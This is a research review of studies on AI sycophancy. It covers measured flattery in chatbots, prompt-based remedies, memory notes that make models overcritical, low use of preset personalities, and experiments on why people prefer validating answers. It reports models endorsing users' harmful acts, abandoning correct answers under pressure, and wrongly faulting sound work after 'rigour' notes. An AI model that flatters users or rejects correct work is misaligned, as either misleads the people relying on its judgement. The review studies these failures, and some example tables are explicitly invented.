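The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. S is 0 if the remark makes no difference and 1 if the model is ten times as likely to say yes when the user leans that way. A negative score means the model tends to go against the user. Without any remedy, the six models' average scores ranged from −0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.66 for Gemma 3, which was therefore between four and five times as likely to say yes after a nudge in that direction.

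The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This instruction reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout and made Claude Haiku more inclined to disagree with the user. The reductions were smallest when the user sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

A set procedure worked much better. The model had to note what the user's remark suggested, consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer as if the user had expressed no view, and then decide. Ten worked examples showed the model how to do this. At medium certainty, the procedure lowered Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07. A score of 0.97 means the model was about nine times as likely to say yes when nudged towards yes, and 0.07 means it was about 1.2 times as likely.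 Claude Haiku overcorrected again, reaching −0.37 when the user sounded certain. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence while following the procedure.

A user could fit the five steps into custom instructions, but the ten examples probably wouldn't fit on a free plan. Bhalla and Gligorić did not report results for the steps alone. The models also had to give one-word answers to questions with no agreed solution, so the scores measure how steady their answers were, not whether they were right.

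The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that turning users' statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy substantially more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. This was true whether a separate model did the rewriting or the answering model rephrased the input first, though using a separate model worked better. The one-model version could serve as a custom instruction, for example: "Before you answer, restate what I've said as a neutral question." The method relies on models being more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, a result that Bhalla and Gligorić credit to *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026).

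Plain instructions have had better results elsewhere. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine downloadable models on personal dilemmas, disputes in which a Reddit community had blamed the poster, and statements that rested on unsupported assumptions. Adding a line that asked for an independent judgement tended to reduce sycophancy, while adding one that sought validation often increased it. The wording may explain why these results differ from those of AISI and *SWAY*, since "make an independent judgement" tells the model what to do and "do not be sycophantic" tells it only what to avoid, but the models and tasks also differed. For the disputes and statements, the scoring treated any agreement with the user as sycophantic, so a model that always disagreed would have got a perfect score.

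Another approach is to hide which side of a dispute is the user's. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed models two sides of a dispute and labelled one as the user's. They tried telling the model not to favour the user, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it hadn't been told. They also replaced the labels with letters, so that the prompt no longer identified the user's side. As their title indicates, they favour blinding, which has an advantage over an instruction to be impartial because it removes the information the model would need to favour the user.

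### When the model finds fault with everything

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of overcorrection. In the experiment, a user described a setback caused by lax feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that somebody had approved without checking, and complained about getting reassurance instead of corrections. The model could save a note for later. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the model unrelated work to judge. This resembles the Reddit advice to store a critical role in memory, except that the model writes the note.

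Without a note, the five Claude models found flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With one, the rate rose to 45.8% for Opus 4.8, 53.9% for Fable 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7 and 64.5% for Sonnet 5. All five also gave too little credit to fully correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems. With a note, Opus 4.7 also behaved like a contrarian. When the researchers showed it two poems and attributed the better one to the user, it preferred that poem 24% of the time, compared with 55% without a note.

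The figures for Fable 5 give a rough estimate of discrimination (D) if a passed argument counts as praise. Without a note, the model missed the fallacy in 18.7% of flawed arguments and wrongly faulted at most 4% of sound ones, so D was at least 0.77. With notes asking for rigour, it passed only 46.1% of the sound arguments, so D was at most 0.46 even if it caught every fallacy. There were only 40 sound arguments, so the exact values are uncertain, but the fall is large.

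Liang and colleagues identify two causes. A note may state a broader rule than the user intended, or the model may apply a note with suitable limits too widely. About 92% of the notes about rigour contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and most notes recorded a standing preference rather than a single episode.

Custom instructions are prone to the same problem because they are included in every chat. Suppose 30 of a user's 100 chats are about drafts, and the user wants tough criticism only in those. "Always challenge me" would also apply to the other 70, including one in which the user correctly spots a mistake in an invoice. The user could limit the request to drafts by writing "When I share a draft, look for serious problems", though a model may still apply it elsewhere.

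A saved memory of a user's distress can push the model in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues had other users describe a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and ask for kindness. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. Sonnet 5 chose the user's weaker poem in 84.0% of pairs, up from 52.5%. Someone who writes a demanding custom instruction and later confides in ChatGPT during a bad week could have both influences at once. The researchers tested each kind of note separately, so their results do not show which would prevail.

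### Personal details and agreement

The user profiles that made models more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests described synthetic people. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. They then gave five models ten everyday disputes adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

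The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model distilled from that history. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
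| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with a prompt to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this prompt mattered more than the details in the profile. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made some models more sycophantic, raising the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

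Most of these increases are larger than the 7-point average Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and questions. Jain and colleagues used real conversations, which makes their result more relevant to everyday use, although they had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not give outside software access to their memory features. GPT-5.1's stability suggests that the problem is not inevitable.

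Kelley and Riedl, at Northeastern University, examined tone and judgement separately. They added invented user profiles to prompts for nine models, without saying how to use them, and had another model compare each personalised answer with a generic one. If the profile made no difference, the comparison should favour the personalised answer on any given quality about 50% of the time.

On questions seeking personal advice, the personalised answer was more validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged or deferential in 70.0%, but it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. So personal details made the models gentler and more willing to question the user's assumptions. In disputes where the user was at fault, the details again softened the tone but did not consistently change how the models assigned blame. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the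 user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

A check with one model, Qwen3 235B, ruled out the prompt's extra length as the cause. Adding neutral text had no significant effect on openness to the user's position, but adding a few demographic facts did. These percentages come from simulated users and show how often the personalised answer had more of a quality, not how much more.

The two studies seem to disagree about moral disputes, since memory profiles made three of the models Jain and colleagues tested much less likely to find fault with the user. The instruction to personalise in that study may explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction, and their invented profiles described traits such as age and personality without drawing on earlier chats. If the instruction is the cause, a product's own memory prompt could work against a user's request for candour, and the user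 would not be able to see why.

### Fading over long chats

Users also complain that their instructions wear off, and models do tend to abandon their positions in long conversations. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position for ten rounds while another challenged it. The odds that the defender had abandoned its position rose by a factor of about 1.6 with each round. Knowing the challenger's profile did not significantly increase switching, but the defender switched sides more often when the challenger built its arguments around supposed personal experience. That experience also gave the defender new content to consider, so some of the switching may have been reasonable.

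The experiment shows pressure building up rather than an instruction losing its force, although Kelley and Riedl cite earlier research in which models drifted from an assigned role over long conversations. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested anti-sycophancy instructions over several rounds, but put them at the start of each follow-up message. One told the model to be sceptical of information that came directly from the user. This resembles a user repeating the request each time, whereas custom instructions sit at the start and get further from the latest message as the chat grows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the effect of a user profile also shrank when a long conversation separated it from the question.

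Repeating the request next to the draft is therefore a sensible precaution. So is starting a new chat, which Anthropic recommends as one way to counter sycophancy, according to Noshin and colleagues. A new chat clears the pressure that built up in the old one, but not the product's memory.

### A small test of two instructions

Suppose a job applicant wants franker comments on cover letters. Their first attempt at a custom instruction is vague:

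> Be brutally honest. Don't sugarcoat anything.

The model could satisfy this by being curt, or by criticising every letter. A better version might read:

> When I share a draft for feedback, judge it as if a stranger had written it. Say first whether it is ready to send. If it isn't, name the most serious problem and quote the passage. If it is ready, say so and don't look for faults to fill space. Praise only what you can quote. Don't apply this to other chats.

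The opening and closing sentences limit the instruction to drafts, which should reduce the misfires that Liang and colleagues found. Treating the author as a stranger is based on blinding, although the model can still identify who sent the letter. Asking for quotations makes both praise and criticism easier to check, and the instruction explicitly allows the model to approve good work. These effects are plausible, but this exact wording is untested, so the applicant should try it out.

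They can copy the method of Rashkin and colleagues by planting flaws. They take ten letters that they have good reason to think are sound, perhaps because each one led to an interview, and make a damaged copy of each. One copy misspells the employer's name, another describes the wrong job, and a third claims experience that the CV contradicts. The applicant pastes in the CV and the job advert with every letter, uses a new chat each time, and always asks: "Here is my cover letter. Is it ready to send?" Memory stays off, so that the instruction is the only thing that changes. These results are invented:

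| Instruction | Sound letters called ready | Damaged letters called ready | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.3 |
| Vague | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Better | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 |

Compared with no instruction, the vague instruction catches four more damaged letters but also rejects five more sound ones. An applicant who tested only damaged letters would miss those wrong rejections and call the instruction a success. The better instruction catches as many damaged letters as the vague one and rejects only one more sound letter than no instruction does.

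Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. If g is the share of sound letters passed, b the share of damaged letters passed and n the number of each, the standard error of D is approximately

√[g(1 − g)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

For the better instruction this is 0.18, which gives a margin of error of about 0.35. Forty pairs would halve that margin. The applicant should also read the reasons for each rejection, because a model that rejects a letter with a misspelt employer's name but criticises only its length has missed the flaw. Finally, they should repeat a few trials with memory switched on, since that is how they will normally use the product.

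## How few users change the settings

Presets and custom instructions can only help people who use them. The closest thing to a public usage figure comes from OpenAI's investigation into why its models mentioned goblins. It found that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. This figure is often too weak to support the conclusions readers might draw from it.

### What the 2.5% measures

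OpenAI counted responses, not users. The two shares match only if people who chose Nerdy were as active as everyone else. Let s be Nerdy's share of responses, and suppose each Nerdy user received r times as many responses as each other user. Nerdy's share of users, u, is then

u = s ÷ [s + r(1 − s)]

If s is 2.5% and Nerdy users were as active as other users, they made up 2.5% of all users. If they were three times as active, they made up 0.8%, and if they were half as active, 4.9%. The formula also assumes that each person used Nerdy either always or never, though some probably tried it only briefly.

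Activity varies widely between users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected full chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median person had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162. A quarter had 15 or fewer and another quarter had 193 or more, so a few heavy users can count for more than many occasional ones.

The 2.5% also covers only one preset, Nerdy. ChatGPT offered seven personalities, including Nerdy, in January 2026, according to 9to5Mac. Together they would have produced 17.5% of responses if all seven had been equally popular, but nothing suggests that they were, and Candid might have had 1% or 10%. OpenAI described Nerdy to users as exploratory and enthusiastic, so choosing it does not amount to asking for candour.

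### The missing count

We found no figure from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the share of users who choose Candid or write an instruction against flattery. One may exist, since companies scatter such numbers across blog posts, interviews and social media.

Donated chat histories might provide an independent count of how many users change their settings, if the files include those settings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have one such collection. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built another, InVivoGPT, from the records of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. But neither project's research questions concern settings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella study what people use ChatGPT for, what they discuss and how they engage with it, while *Bowling with ChatGPT* examines how topics change, how people relate to the chatbot and who steers the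 conversation.

A count from either collection would probably overstate how many users in general change the settings. The InVivoGPT donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people who do paid online tasks and were comfortable exporting their own data. Both groups probably know ChatGPT's menus better than occasional users do.

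OpenAI can evidently tell who has written custom instructions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. It compared users with custom instructions with those without, looking for signs of emotional use such as seeking comfort or calling the chatbot a friend. The comparison found no meaningful difference, but it does not give the size of either group. The number of users asking for candour would be smaller than the number with custom instructions, because many people use them to state their job or ask for bullet points.

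Most research on what people write in custom instructions samples people who have written some. For *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), Clark and colleagues searched four Reddit forums for comments that contained an instruction. Their collection can show what these users ask for, but not what share of users write instructions, because it leaves out everyone who never wrote one. The figure of 7.97% for forum discussions about anti-flattery prompts has a similar limitation. *Offscript* (2025), a paper on whether models obey custom instructions, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people use the feature than to which prompts work.

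Requests to save a memory are a rough proxy for how often users change settings, because a user can tell ChatGPT to remember that they prefer frank answers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from 80 InVivoGPT donors. They searched the messages that triggered each memory for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked.

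Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found an even lower share in a larger sample. Of 12,112 memories from 766 people, 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Garimella used an AI model to label the memories and describes the analysis as a first pass, which may partly explain the gap between the two results.

These percentages have the same problem as the 2.5%, because they are shares of memories, not people. Garimella's 0.6% comes to about 73 memories. If each belonged to a different person, nearly one in ten of the 766 people would have asked ChatGPT to remember something. The share also depends on how often ChatGPT saves notes on its own. If it saved half as many unprompted, the same 73 requests would be about 1.2% of all memories.

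### Choosing a model by hand

Better numbers exist for a different choice. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to pick one such as o3 from a menu. GPT-5 decides for itself when to think longer, as OpenAI explained at its launch. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published figures on daily use, which Willison quotes:

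| Users | Used a reasoning model each day, before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

Paying subscribers had a financial reason to explore the model menu, but only 7% of them used a reasoning model on a given day. Daily use more than tripled once the product could choose the model for them. Fast Company (2025) took the figures as evidence that many people were not using AI to its fullest.

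Choosing a reasoning model is only loosely comparable to asking for candour. Many questions do not need a reasoning model, so not choosing one was often sensible, and most people could not tell from a name like "o3" what the model was for. "Candid" is easier to understand. The figures are also daily, so someone who used o3 only on Fridays would be missing from most of them, whereas a preset needs choosing only once. Altman also did not separate people whom GPT-5 switched to reasoning from people who asked for it during a busy launch week. Still, use changed greatly after the product's automatic behaviour changed.

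GPT-4o provides a second comparison. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), so most users could not have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), the 0.1% would be 2% of those who had the option.

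Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% amounted to about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption may be low, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. The people in the 0.1% deliberately chose a model known for pleasing people, and some of them complained that its successor felt colder. So people who make the effort to change how a chatbot behaves are not always looking for candour.

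Users of older software were also reluctant to change settings. In *Do users change their settings?* (2011), the usability researcher Jared Spool described an informal study in which his team asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored their settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed anything. They were probably more skilled than most users, since they could find a configuration file on their hard disk. The study is a useful precedent, but it was already old when Spool wrote about it, and a word processor's settings differ from a chatbot's personality, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many people use Candid.

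### Why defaults stick

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep a default, and the first is effort. OpenAI offers custom instructions on every plan and platform, but a user still has to find the page, decide what they want and put it into words. They may have to do this for several chatbots. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, Kaye's survey of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week, found that they used, or had regularly used, 4.2 different ones on average. Kaye works for Inflection AI, a chatbot company, and the count includes voice assistants such as Siri. Few people would set up the same preference for frankness in four places, especially since the median respondent used only one chatbot daily.

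A default can also look like a recommendation. Spool's team noticed that nearly everyone had Word's automatic saving switched off, although it would have protected their work. When the researchers asked why, people said Microsoft must have had a reason. Spool then learned from someone at Microsoft that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, and zero meant "off". A ChatGPT user might likewise assume that OpenAI made the most accurate personality the default and offers the others for fun.

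Finally, people judge the alternatives against the default. Someone used to warm answers may mainly notice the loss of warmth when they try Candid, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A user who started with Candid might find the standard style padded. The protests that brought GPT-4o back are consistent with this, though people who simply liked the model better would have protested too.

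The combined effect can be strong. In a classic experiment, Johnson and Goldstein (2003), *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, people were asked online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% who stayed donors when that was the default. In a third group, who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The first group's low figure was therefore a poor guide to what people would choose when asked directly.

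Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 such studies, with 73,675 participants, in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and a common conversion turns it into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^(πd/√3)

An effect size of d = 0.68 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.4, so if half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, about 77% would have it when they had to opt out.

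Results varied widely around that average. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The ease of keeping the default did not help explain the variation, so laziness alone may not explain why users neglect chatbot settings.

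The true average may be smaller than 0.68, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this across a broader collection of experiments on nudges, meaning changes to how a choice is presented. The correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the evidence was too weak to settle whether there was any average effect. But the effects still varied, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does little. The correction covered a different set of studies, so one cannot apply the same reduction to the 0.68.

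Even the uncorrected average would be a bad forecast for chatbot settings. Suppose 2.5% of users choose Candid today. If OpenAI made it the default, multiplying the odds by 3.4 would mean that only about 8% kept it, which is hard to believe given that more than 95% of Spool's Word users kept all their settings as they were. One likely reason for the gap is that many experiments asked people to make a choice, as Johnson and Goldstein did, while a ChatGPT user can go for years without opening the personality menu and so never face one.

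### Three kinds of non-user

If few users change a setting, those who leave it alone would include people who do not know it exists, people who know but do not bother, and people who are content with the default. The invented figures below describe two groups of 100 users with the same adoption rate.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Use Candid | 3 | 3 |
| Would want it but do not know about it | 50 | 5 |
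| Know about it and want it, but do not bother | 27 | 10 |
| Content with the default | 20 | 82 |

In population A, 80 out of 100 people want franker answers, and 77 of them go without. In population B, only 18 out of 100 want them. A company that knew only that 3% of its users had changed their settings could not tell which population it had.

The best available evidence on the size of these groups comes from a survey of 109 people on a related subject, system prompts (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*). About 12% did not know that system prompts existed, 43% knew and 45% had suspected something of the kind. Awareness of the personality menu could be higher, since the menu is visible, or lower, since these participants used AI often and rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average.

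Most participants (79%) wanted to influence the system prompt, 13% did not, and 8% only wanted to know how it was designed. The most popular form of control was setting preferences without having to write the prompt (20%), followed by picking from ready-made options (15%) and automatic adaptation (14%). Only 8% wanted to edit the text freely. ChatGPT already offers something close to the first three, so its settings should be widely used if wanting control were enough to make people change them.

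That suggests a sizeable group would like control but do not act on it, though the survey cannot prove this. Respondents could say yes to more control without taking the time to use it. Neumann and colleagues also asked about influence in general, and someone who wants to set the length of answers or protect their privacy may not want criticism. Nobody in the survey had to choose between a flattering answer and a frank one.

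Some people get what they want without changing the settings. They can ask for a frank opinion in the message itself, or ChatGPT may save a preference it has detected. Garimella describes one such memory, which records that the user wants concise replies with bullet points. A count of presets would class such users as accepting the default, even though they have customised ChatGPT.

Showing people the choice would help separate the groups. When Neumann and colleagues asked participants when they would like to exercise control, 47% chose a settings page and 38% chose first use (they could pick more than one). OpenAI could show a random half of new users a screen with the presets in shuffled order and no default, as Johnson and Goldstein did with their third group. Suppose 3% of the other half eventually found Candid. If 30% of those shown the screen picked it, ignorance and effort would explain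 much of the low use. If 4% picked it, most people probably do not want it.

People do customise a chatbot when the product is built for it. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) followed about 22 people using ChatLab, a tool for designing one's own supportive chatbot. Each made at least one persona, and together they made 118. All but three also chose custom avatars. These people had volunteered for a study of customisation, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about the average user. Even so, some of them rarely or never used the voice options, often because they shared a room with others.

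A choice screen would have its own bias. New users have not yet been misled by excessive praise for a business plan, and Candid's description, "direct and encouraging, with honest feedback", sounds appealing to almost anyone. It would be more informative to measure how many users still had Candid selected a month later, after it had criticised something they cared about.

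## Why people rate validating answers higher

People can prefer a validating answer in three senses. They may like it, which researchers measure with ratings of quality, trust or satisfaction. They may choose the same chatbot again. Or they may still think that choice was right on reflection, once they know how the chatbot treats other people and what its advice led to.

Suppose the would-be dog groomer reads "Good plan, sign the lease", gives the answer five stars and returns to the same chatbot the next day for help with a logo. A month later the van is losing £15 a day, and she learns that the chatbot praises four out of five bad plans. She liked the answer and chose the chatbot again, but she may now wish she had asked a franker one. Researchers have often measured liking and sometimes choice, but the main experiments did not measure whether users still endorse their choice once they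 know how the chatbot behaves.

### How often models and people affirm a user

Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test, in which models cleared 51% of posters whom the community had blamed, was part of a larger study published in *Science* in March 2026. The eleven models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, three versions of Llama, two of Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

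The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements in which people described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed these acts 47% of the time on average. Another 3,027 prompts were requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The human answers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers label each model with its difference from the 39%, which suggests that they mean percentage points and would put the average model at about 87%. If they mean a relative increase, it would be about 58%.

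The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is ambiguous in the same way. The October 2025 preprint gave 50% overall and 47% for the advice requests.

These rates count only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which made up 885 of the 3,027 advice answers for the median model. The researchers dropped the rest because two human annotators agreed on 84% of explicit cases but only 49% when they also had to identify neutral and implicit answers. When the researchers instead divided explicit endorsements by all advice answers, Qwen and the smaller Mistral model endorsed users less often than humans did, while the other nine models still endorsed them more often.

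### Experiments on imagined and real conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that blamed them. Some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine.

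The second experiment, with 801 participants, is missing from the preprint. It used the machine-like replies, and some participants were told that a person had written them.

In the third study, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The researchers also gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without these instructions, and both models endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic version did.

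The table shows how many points higher or lower scores were with sycophantic replies than with disapproving ones. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and all the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied style | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
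| Perceived quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more inclined to use the model again. Of the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% included an apology or admission of fault after a disapproving reply from the model, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

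Tone did not significantly affect participants' conviction or willingness to repair. Participants thought better of a reply when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than when they believed an AI had written it.

The live chats show that people rate an adviser who always takes their side above one who never does. This is not a comparison of flattery with candour, because a candid model would have sided with some participants and not with others. One model had instructions to approve of everyone and the other to approve of no one, so either would have had a discrimination (D) of 0 if it followed its instructions perfectly. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the affirmation.

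Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The study measured liking through ratings of quality and trust, and choice only through what participants said they would do. It did not measure endorsement. Participants in the live chats rated their model before learning whether it had been set to agree or disagree. Asking them to rate it again afterwards would have been a simple test of endorsement.

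### Failing to notice the bias

Participants showed little sign of recognising the sycophantic model as biased. Cheng and colleagues counted how many described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased when they wrote down their impressions after the conversation or reply. The share was 7% for the sycophantic model and 8% for the disapproving one, a difference that chance could explain. One participant praised the AI for "helpful guidance free from bias". The count covers only people who raised the subject themselves, so it does not measure what the rest thought.

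In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots about politically divisive subjects such as gun rights and abortion, as Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

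Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. Their study measured enjoyment and perceived bias, which both concern liking. It had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

Trusting an adviser who agrees may be partly reasonable. Suppose a user is 80% sure of being right, and the adviser is equally likely to be good (correct 90% of the time) or useless (correct half the time). A good adviser will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a useless one with probability 0.5. If the adviser agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to about 34%. A user doesn't have to be vain to reason this way, but the reasoning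 fails if the adviser agrees with everyone, and a user who sees only their own conversation can't easily find that out.

### Neutral and ordinary chatbots

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their participants may simply have disliked being blamed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral chatbot. They created its replies by running GPT-4o's ordinary replies through the model again to remove any validating language.

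In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. This is better evidence of what people would choose than a stated intention to return, because participants had tried the alternatives, though their choice had no consequences.

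People liked how talking to the sycophantic chatbot made them feel, but did not find its information better. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for recognising the user's strengths (d = 0.73), for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for giving certainty (d = 0.39). The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was too small to distinguish from chance (d = 0.07).

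The preference did not wear off quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations, many about questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People might weigh that drawback on reflection, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they would still choose the chatbot if they knew about it.

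In another experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Part of the difference Cheng and colleagues observed may therefore come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. But the two teams asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

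*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one by giving GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or none. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, point out problems and hold its position unless given new evidence, while remaining respectful. A user might get something similar from a good custom instruction. The two sycophantic versions had to validate users, one mildly and the other even when that made it less accurate.

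The instructions strongly affected accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version, which resisted them, 0.78 points below the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these.

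Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on two emails. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, and those with the ordinary model added 9, but the final emails were no better. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so frank feedback may have had little room to help. Naveed and Fain measured liking, not choice or endorsement, and could not tell whether participants disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner. Isley and colleagues' work on receptiveness suggests that a better manner might recover some of the lost approval.

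Users can like a chatbot less when it is more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before most decisions, participants talked to either a chatbot that behaved like ordinary products or one instructed to make them feel confident in their initial leaning. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported that leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

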